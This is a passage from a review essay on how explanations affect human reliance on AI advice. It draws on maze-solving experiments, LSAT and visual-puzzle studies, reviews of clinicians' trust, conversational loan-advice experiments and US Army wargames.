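Here p is her estimate of how often the AI is right, so 1 − p is the chance that it is wrong this time. d is the chance that checking would catch an error, and G is what she gains by catching one. The checking cost, c, is the time and effort she spends, expressed in money, whether or not there is an error to find.

If she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, checking catches 90% of errors, and each error she catches earns her $1, then checking an answer is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $1 = $0.18 on average. The costs in this table are illustrative.

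| Case | Checking cost | Does she check? | Wrong answers she accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard maze, no explanation | $0.30 | No | All |
| Hard maze, highlighted route | $0.05 | Yes | One in ten |
| Hard maze, long written directions | $0.30 | No | All |
| Easy maze, with or without an explanation | $0.05 | Yes | One in ten |

On the hard maze, the highlighted route lowers the cost of checking the AI's answer from above 18 cents to below it, so she checks. Written directions don't change what she does, because following "left, up, right, up" through a large maze is about as tiring as solving it. On the easy maze, she would have checked without an explanation.

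The rule also suggests how an explanation can do harm. If a fluent explanation convinces her that the AI is right 95% of the time, checking is worth only 0.05 × 0.9 × $1 = $0.045, and she stops checking even the highlighted route. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people less accurate on some tasks when the AI was wrong, and this may be part of the reason.

People don't actually do this calculation, and the rule leaves out some things that matter. For example, checking can lead someone to reject a correct answer, and some people enjoy mazes enough to solve them without a reward.

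### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze-solving studies with 731 people recruited online. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The "AI" was a simulation that gave the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Its wrong routes always went through a wall. During practice, but not afterwards, participants learned whether their answers were right.

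In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a highlighted route. Half of them did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the other half did 15 hard ones. In the second study, another 170 people saw the routes as written directions instead of highlights. In a fourth study, 114 people did only hard mazes, and each earned $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the study and $0.50 in the other.

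The researchers' estimates appear to be in log-odds, which convert to the odds ratios below. A ratio of 2 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were twice as high in the first condition as in the second.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone vs highlighted route | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Answer alone vs highlighted route | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
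| Answer alone vs highlighted route | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| $0.01 vs $0.50 per correct answer | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

On hard mazes, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance. Someone who would have accepted three in four of the AI's wrong answers without it would accept about one in three with it. People also became more accurate overall on hard mazes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

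Written directions had no detectable effect on overreliance at any level of difficulty, compared with the answer alone. This is good evidence that an explanation's complexity matters, because the directions described the same route as the highlighting. It also suggests that merely having an explanation did not make people more trusting here.

The results for easier mazes are less certain than the researchers suggest. Their prediction that highlighting would help on medium mazes was not confirmed, but the interval around the estimate includes a large benefit. They also conclude that highlighting made no difference on easy mazes, where the interval is even wider. The better evidence for this conclusion is that people hardly overrelied on the AI on easy mazes to begin with. When they saw only its answer, their odds of accepting a wrong one were about 50 times lower than on medium mazes.

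A small third study tested how far overreliance could fall. Fifteen people saw hard mazes on which the red route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people rarely follow an AI they know is wrong, though the study covered only about 45 decisions. The design also has little practical use, since a program that can detect where its route crosses a wall can choose another route.

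The last study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits for working with the AI's answer alone and a smaller payment for working with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good to the person choosing. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. Nineteen credits were worth less than two cents, so the real costs of checking may have been far smaller than the illustrative ones.

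These studies are about overreliance, not stated trust. The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by never saying how accurate the AI was and by calling its answers "suggestions".

### Which answers can people check?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A maze suits this argument unusually well because the highlighted route contains everything a person needs to judge the answer. Fok and Weld compare mazes to mathematical problems that take a very long time to solve but little time to check. A sudoku is a familiar example.

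A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to say which is nearest. A route to exit C proves that she can get out there, but not that the other two exits are further away. Fok and Weld did not test this case, but they expect that seeing one route would not help her much, whereas seeing the shortest route to each exit would.

The loan officer's feature-importance chart has a similar weakness. Looking up the electrician's missed payments takes her little effort (c is low), but it hardly tests the system's estimate (d is low). If she has only a 10% chance of catching a wrong estimate this way, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or two cents for every dollar at stake. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task.

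Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

This split is very neat, and one reason may be that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. Their theory also fits one result poorly. They say people can use a highlighted passage to verify the answer to a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if the source is trustworthy. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a task like this before they turned to mazes, using Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs with the AI's answer highlighted. They saw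 no large effect and stopped early.

They think five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed for key words. That is plausible, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if researchers can wait until an explanation fails to help and then decide the task was too easy. It would be better to measure how long people take to check answers with and without the explanation, and then use those times to predict where the explanation will reduce overreliance.

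*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) provides some evidence from ordinary work. In the experiment, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 visual assessments with the help of AI. Those who saw heatmaps along with the AI's predictions performed better than those who saw only the predictions. A heatmap can show an inspector where to look for a defect, and she can then look at the product itself.

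If explanations help by letting people check an answer, they do not have to be faithful to help with a single decision. A route drawn by a different program would be just as useful for checking whether exit C is right. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what a system can do, which matters to a loan officer who will use the same system for years.

Some answers cannot be checked when the decision is made. A bank's system may give the same advice on two applicants with identical files, and one may repay while the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer should follow the advice in one case and reject it in the other, though she cannot tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she followed the system when it could be expected to do better than she would. By that standard, she could rely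 on the system appropriately and still turn away an applicant who would have repaid.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Whether an explanation helps depends on more than the difficulty of the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of AI support on two hard tasks. The participants were university students with backgrounds in science and technology, and they earned more for correct answers.

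In one study, 27 students attempted RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose which of eight panels completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. Their average accuracy was 37% before they saw the AI's answer and 50% afterwards. They then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale (p = 0.010).

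A larger study split 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. The AI was right on six. Students working alone got 24.6% right, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with AI support. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave each option. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities, but the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The groups also got partly different puzzles, because the researchers needed sets on which each model was right six times out of ten.

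Written explanations did much better on the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions, and the AI was again right on six. Students who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, 47.0% for those who saw probabilities, and 55.5% for those who saw the expert explanations from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Students did significantly better with the ChatGPT-5 explanations than with each of the alternatives (p < 0.001).

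It is possible to work out where the 24-point gain over the answer alone came from. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations followed 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5%:

gain = 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

About two-thirds of the gain came from accepting good advice and a third from correcting bad advice. Students therefore relied on the AI more appropriately, not just more often, though they still failed to correct over half of its errors. The evidence on error correction is a little weaker than it looks, because the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying mistake. Stated trust did not differ significantly among the three groups who saw more than the AI's answer.

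One likely reason for the contrast is that students could compare the LSAT explanations directly with the questions, since both were in words. To check a written explanation of a RAVEN puzzle, they had to translate it back into shapes, much as people had to trace written directions through a maze. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each possible answer, which may have made the options easier to compare. Pictures alone were not enough, because the RAVEN heatmaps showed which areas had affected the AI's answer but not whether it had found the right pattern.

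Cohen and colleagues point out that the model, the task and the explanations all changed together, so their studies cannot show which was responsible. Each group also had only 20 students. Using written explanations for verbal material and numerical ones for everything else is not always best. In an experiment with 441 participants, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes found that numerical explanations, such as measures of certainty, helped people spot errors, while verbal ones increased reliance and the risk of overreliance.

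### How closely people read explanations

An explanation can make an answer easier to check only if people look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) that many people barely look at explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Most also saw which facts had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

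The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. This was not necessarily careless, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people who decided quickly were no less accurate.

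People spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. The checking rule predicts something like this. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If the participants' errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed and 41% of those where they disagreed. Checking would therefore be worth about two and a half times as much after a disagreement.

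But spending longer on an explanation did not mean people used it well. People spent longest on text and bar charts, which also changed the most minds. Among people with no experience of AI, text persuaded 76.7% to switch when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem. Neutral explanations made people follow an AI more often than its prediction alone did (p = 0.03), but the kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy.

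One proposed way to reduce overreliance is to make people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice. This takes effort and does not make the AI's answer easier to check. A related paper with 300 participants, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), compared this approach with showing the advice straight away. Deciding first increased overreliance in this task, the opposite of what an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found. In the 2026 study, explanations raised stated trust only among people who decided first, and stated trust was only weakly correlated with reliance.

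Making the evidence easy to open may work better. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the documents behind each verdict with one click. They rated these documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In earlier research with links to outside websites, people opened sources only 22% to 28% of the time. However, Warren and colleagues also found that people used the documents less when they had a written explanation, which can give them a reason not to check.

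People may not weigh the evidence they are given. Participants in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) saw evidence for and against the possible answers, but engaged with it only superficially and made no better decisions.

People may also avoid an explanation because they don't want to know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. The checking rule assumes that people can judge what checking is worth, but these results suggest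 they sometimes can't.

### Comparing the three kinds of complexity

Researchers often leave task difficulty out when they measure appropriate reliance, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). People without expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks get harder, with or without an explanation, so researchers who give explanations only for hard tasks could mistake this tendency for an effect of the explanations.

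A trial by researchers at RWI and Ruhr University Bochum should help to separate the two. Andor and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, registered a plan to recruit 9,000 people in the United States, Germany and Spain. Participants will choose between lotteries described in either a simple or a compound format. A simple lottery might offer a 25% chance of winning $10, while a compound one might pay $10 only if two coins both land heads. The odds are the same, but the compound lottery takes more work to understand.

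Another participant or an AI then chooses the lottery, and the person decides whether to overrule the choice. Only some people get an explanation from the AI. The researchers also measure how much money people would need to keep the choice or give it up. They had published no results by early December 2026. The trial can show whether explanations make people accept an AI's choices more often when a task is complex. It will be less useful for judging whether they are right to accept them, since a cautious person and a gambler can reasonably want different lotteries.

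For now, the evidence comes from separate studies that varied different things:

| What was complex | What researchers found | More trust or better-placed trust? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Highlighted routes reduced overreliance on hard mazes, with no clear effect on easy or medium ones (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Better-placed reliance |
| Task | Written explanations helped with hard LSAT questions but not with hard visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Better-placed reliance on the LSAT only |
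| Method | Learning that a method was a simple average reduced use of its advice, and learning that it was a neural network raised it slightly in one experiment (Haubitz and colleagues) | A change in the amount of reliance; relying less increased errors because the advice was good |
| Method | Showing a two-feature formula did not make people follow ordinary price predictions more, but often made them follow badly wrong ones more (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) | Worse-placed reliance |
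| Explanation | Simple explanations raised trust more than detailed ones (Ferguson and colleagues) | More stated trust |
| Explanation | Highlighted routes reduced overreliance more than written directions for the same routes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Better-placed reliance |

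## What experience and the chance to ask questions change

How hard it is to check an answer depends partly on who is checking it. A loan officer who has spent twenty years lending to builders and electricians may quickly see that a chart treats a slow January as lost income. A graduate in her first week would have to find out how such businesses earn their money. The difficulty also depends on what the system lets them do. One bank may show both officers a fixed chart, while another lets them ask what the estimate would be without the missed payments.

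Differences in people's experience, or in their chance to ask questions, could explain why explanations work in one study and fail in another. The two effects are easy to confuse because experiments on professionals have mostly used fixed explanations, while the main experiments on interrogation (putting questions to a system and getting answers) have used people from outside the field.

### Why experts may ignore an explanation

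Experts can compare an explanation with their own knowledge. HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* said they would judge an AI system by how well it matched their own clinical reasoning. Such comparisons should help experts catch errors, but could also make them distrust a good system that reaches its answers in an unfamiliar way.

Experts may also feel they don't need the explanation. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, describes interviews with doctors and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations because reading them delayed a decision, or because they seemed redundant, too complex or irrelevant to the patient. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought.

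*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. If so, a useful explanation has to make the experienced loan officer more willing to change her mind and the graduate less willing.

### What reviews of clinicians found

Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, ten of which measured how explanations affected trust and similar attitudes.

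| Review | Trust rose | Trust fell | No clear effect | Varied with the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The five studies in the earlier review that reported increased trust are weaker evidence than they sound. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about their attitudes and found that those who saw AI's results as explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. In another, 70% of pathologists said explanations had increased their trust. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Like the Spanish clinicians who rated explainability above accuracy, many of these people were giving an opinion about explanations. Such opinions are common. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that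 understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, though only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights.

Jackson and colleagues used stricter criteria than the earlier review. They excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would have removed at least four of the earlier review's ten, and they required clinicians to have used a system. Under these criteria, the results split almost evenly. Some of the falls in trust were welcome, because in two studies trust fell when the system explained wrong advice. But in three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Of the 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found a decline.

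These tallies show that the effect is inconsistent, but they don't show its average size because they give a study of 30 people the same weight as a study of 300.

### Do experienced people trust AI less?

Jackson and colleagues found five studies that compared experts' and non-experts' opinions of AI. In four of them, experts said they trusted it less or thought it less helpful. The difference in behaviour was less consistent. Experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship.

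One study in Jackson and colleagues' review gives a reason to doubt their suggestion that experts' lower trust may be about right because they have less to gain from AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right about 19 of them (79%) and gave no explanations. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. But those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time on their own, compared with 63.5% for the others, so they had almost as much to gain.

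Most of the dermatologists did not get that gain. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in only 10% of cases, and the advice raised their overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

An experiment with X-rays suggests that specialists may benefit less from explanations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. The explanations were marks on the X-ray, which made the non-radiologists more accurate (p = 0.042) but had no clear effect on the radiologists (p = 0.12). These results don't establish that the groups differed, since the radiologists may have had a smaller benefit that the study could not detect. The marks had little or no effect on trust in either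 group, so the non-radiologists seem to have made better decisions without trusting the AI more.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, which showed parts of earlier images that the model had found similar. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. When the explanation was added, the weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. None of the three changes that followed the explanation was statistically significant.

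Individual clinicians reacted very differently. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit, though a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong relationship. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model judged images differently than they did. The loan officer might likewise lose trust in a system that gives little weight to what she has always looked at first.

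Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on skilled players in a question-answering competition who worked with an AI. They missed good advice in 3.9% of cases and followed bad advice in 1.7%. The stronger players were better at judging when to use the AI, and players' trust improved over seven rounds. Practice with a particular system may therefore matter, in addition to knowledge of the subject.

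### Knowing the subject and knowing about AI

Studies that divide people into "experts" and "novices" don't always mean the same kind of expertise. An expert may be someone who understands machine learning or someone who knows the subject the system is used for, such as a cardiologist who may know nothing about machine learning.

Küper and colleagues found that more years in dermatology were associated with lower trust and reliance, but enjoying technology and feeling in control of it had no detectable effect on either. *When AI Persuades* (2026) asked people how familiar they were with AI, which is not quite the same as liking technology, and showed some of them deliberately misleading explanations. People with little or no familiarity gave the misleading explanations an average trust rating of 4.72, compared with 4.21 among AI experts. The experts were somewhat warier of these than of ordinary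 explanations, which they rated at 4.59. However, the effect of familiarity was uneven across the levels in between.

It is less clear that knowing about AI improves decisions. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust, and another in which clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated it as more useful. In the two studies of decisions, such knowledge made no difference or did harm. This is too little evidence to settle the matter, but it gives a bank no reason to expect a course on machine learning to substitute for twenty years of lending experience.

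People also learn what explanations are good for by using them. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, physicians considered explanations more important after working through some cases with them, while nurses' views did not change.

### An explanation behind a button

The simplest way to give users some choice is to let them open an explanation when they want one. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for DARPA that tested this with 263 civilians who had no medical training, so its results are weak evidence about medics or military staff.

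Participants read about an emergency and chose which of two casualties to treat first. They then saw what an AI had decided in a similar case and rated their trust in it. One group could click a button to see the AI's explanation, a second saw it by default, and a third got none.

People trusted the AI more when it made the same choice they did, with 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (p = 0.02). Someone with an even chance of giving a high rating to an AI that disagreed with her would have about a 65% chance if it agreed. The questionnaire also covered whether the AI approached decisions as the participant did, which probably accounts for some of this effect.

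The evidence on explanations is weaker. The odds of a higher trust rating were 0.64 times as large for people who got no explanation as for people who could open one with a button, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10, 95% interval about 0.38 to 1.08). Removing explanations could therefore have lowered trust a good deal or not at all. Showing explanations by default instead of behind the button made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.82). The paper does not report how many people pressed the button.

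Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. Their own estimates point the other way. The odds ratio of 0.64 applies to people who disagreed with the AI. For people who agreed, the model multiplies it by 1.41:

0.64 × 1.41 = 0.90

A ratio of 0.90 is closer to 1, so the lack of an explanation seems to have mattered less to people who agreed. But the factor of 1.41 was far from significant (p = 0.36), so the study can't really show which group explanations helped more. It also can't show whether anyone's trust was well placed, because the cases had no right answer.

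### Asking "what if"

A user learns more by asking questions than by reading a fixed explanation only if the answers give her new information. With an interactive counterfactual, the loan officer could lower the electrician's debts and see how the estimated risk changed. If it went up, she would know something was wrong with the model.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, compared kinds of explanation in a loan approval game. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when people could question the system. Supporters of interrogation would predict this order, but the study had only 15 participants, or about four per group, so the difference between detailed explanations and questioning could easily be chance. The paper also gives the number of loan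 cases as five in one place and fifteen in another, and describes its trust scale inconsistently.

Each participant used two AIs, one that was right about 90% of the time and one that was right about 65% of the time. Sunny observed that people were more accepting of even the less accurate one when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, which is worrying if it holds up in a larger study. Explanations influenced novices the most, but "novice" here meant someone unfamiliar with AI, not with lending. All the trust scores came from questionnaires.

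A much larger experiment measured behaviour. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature importance and a what-if tool. A third got the same explanations by choosing questions from a menu in a scripted chat. A fourth used a version of that chat adapted to draw attention to the facts behind their own decisions. The last group could type any question to an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4 and used the same five kinds of explanation.

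| Type of explanation | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy | Average time in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
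| Free chat with GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

People given any of the four kinds of explanation followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. When the AI was wrong, free chat did the most harm, significantly more than the dashboard. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the percentages in that column are rough, but the gap between 57% and 11% is very large.

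Chatting also took a long time, so it probably did little to lower the cost of checking the AI's advice.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed list of questions and answers. The 42 participants, who worked in fields such as marketing, operations and healthcare, predicted how many bicycles people would rent at a given hour. All could see charts of how a deliberately flawed model worked. Each participant practised with either the chatbot or the list, then made new predictions without it.

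Both groups beat the model, but the chatbot group did no better than the group with the fixed list. Its average error was 101 rentals, compared with 98 for the fixed-list group. The chatbot group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of the model's weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the fixed-list group. None of these differences was significant. Participants used the help only modestly, so the result may reflect how rarely people ask questions more than how much they learn from the answers.

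### Information or a sense of control?

The dashboard and the scripted chat in the loan experiment gave people access to the same information, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of conversation. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how well they felt they understood the system, or in how appropriately they relied on it. Compared with people who got no explanations, both groups found the system more understandable and predictable, but they did not rate it significantly more reliable.

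The free chat seems to have left people less informed. He and colleagues compared the three facts that participants said had most influenced their decision with the three that had most influenced the AI's. The match was significantly worse after free chat than with the dashboard or either scripted chat. This test of understanding is imperfect because someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would also score badly. But disagreement is an unlikely explanation, since people who chatted freely were the least likely to stick to their own correct answers. He and colleagues think a fluent conversation strengthens people's illusion that they have understood.

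People may also like to ask questions because it gives them a sense of control, but none of these experiments measured that separately. Being able to ask questions is also different from having control over the decision. The acute-care clinicians stressed that they must be able to override an AI's recommendation, and in DARPA's self-driving project people could change what the car did. If the loan officer can question the system for an hour but needs her manager's permission to depart from its advice, she has very little control, even if the conversation makes her feel she has more.

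Being able to question the system may still inform people who know what to ask. The experienced officer might test whether the estimate changes when the electrician's slow months fall in summer instead of winter. The graduate is more likely to ask "Why is the risk so high?" and get the same chart she would have seen anyway. The loan experiment is mostly evidence about people like the graduate, and evidence about people who know the field is very limited. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, had five people with healthcare backgrounds use both a chat assistant and a dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease. The participants found the chat easier to start with, but valued seeing general and patient-specific information together on the dashboard. The three who gave interviews all wanted a tool that combined the two.

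To separate the effect of experience from the effect of being able to ask questions, a bank could randomly give half of its experienced officers and half of its new ones a system they can question, and give the others a fixed chart. It could include some estimates it knew to be wrong and count how many each group caught.

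## Evidence from military wargames and targeting experiments

No army seems to have run the same test on its own officers. Most of the evidence on how soldiers treat AI advice comes from wargames, in which officers play out a campaign or a crisis, and from a few experiments. One observation from the wargames is that experienced staff trust an AI's decisions when they can ask questions about them. If that is right, officers differ from the lay people in He and colleagues' loan experiment, who were worst at resisting bad advice when they could ask whatever they liked.

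### Staff officers who questioned an AI

The clearest example comes from the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a wargame there in which a language model acted as umpire. The staff had given the model army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' forces. Each turn, they told it what their units would do, and the model estimated the result.

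On the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies tried to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power and the enemy only 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's answer cited the artillery and aircraft supporting the battalion. It had taken their effects from tables in its reference material. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support.

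| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers concluded that the first estimate had been sound and that they had underrated the supporting fire.

Rerunning the turn was a good way to test whether the explanation was faithful. Weakening the supporting fire lowered the estimate, as it should have if the supporting fire had produced the high figure. But the test could not show that 75% was realistic, because the same model produced all four figures, and a model that greatly overrated air support would have passed too. The staff had good reason to be suspicious, because earlier in the same game the model had consistently favoured the friendly side when they gave it detailed instructions.

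The article does not give the number of players, and nobody measured trust. The evidence for trust is that the staff accepted the result, according to an instructor and two students who want the army to use the technology more widely. The staff accepted it only after running their own check, so the explanation alone may not have been enough.

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a larger game the college held on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers planned a campaign against a powerful enemy in the Indo-Pacific. The officers knew much about military operations but were new to building and instructing AI agents. They had two hours of training on how to word requests and overrule the model.

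After each turn, the officers spent 60 to 90 seconds questioning the model. For example, they could tell it to recalculate the effects of a strike using a particular planning document. They corrected loss estimates that looked too optimistic, and made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated enemy missile salvos. The model also flagged a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed.

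These officers used their questions to reject some outputs and accept others, as appropriate reliance requires. But the organisers did not report how many of the model's errors the officers caught or missed. Each turn's output was 800 to 1,200 words long, which takes most people three to five minutes to read, so a 90-second check could have covered only part of it unless someone had read it beforehand.

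The article comes closest to describing a change in trust when it mentions that one foreign officer was at first sceptical of the model's use of probabilities. By the fourth turn, the group was using the model's output to coordinate allied strikes. The two groups completed nine turns between them in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed no more than two in the same time. This is good evidence that the AI made the game faster, but it doesn't show that the officers trusted the AI when they should have.

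### A flawed plan at the War College

Officers at the US Army War College reacted very differently in a game on 18 July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that could use Donovan, a military AI system running on the language model GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of problems in earlier games, but the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it.

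The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it and noticed the problem only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the players had anchored on the plan, meaning that they stayed close to the first proposal they saw. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because it took so long to correct the plan.

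In their account, nobody asks Donovan to justify the plan, so the game cannot show whether an explanation would have exposed the mistake or made the plan more persuasive. The player who defended the plan did so after the team had found the flaw, so lack of information was probably not the only problem.

Another War College game, on 1 July, had more mixed results. Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they had not simply copied it. But neither they nor the AI considered what the crisis might mean for Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf blame this on generative AI's inability to reason about unprecedented situations. That conclusion is too broad for one exercise with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, especially since the scenario did not mention Taiwan.

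Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They advise planners to think about a problem before consulting an AI, and to see models fail in training before using them in real operations. The first suggestion is plausible, but civilian experiments on deciding before consulting an AI have had conflicting results.

### What a wargame can establish

One game is enough to show that a behavior is possible. These games show that trained officers can question a model and correct it within a couple of minutes, and that others can defend a bad plan because it came from a machine. Watching them can also suggest why. At the Staff College, for instance, the officers had tables to check the umpire's figures against, while the War College team had asked for a whole plan, which is harder to check.

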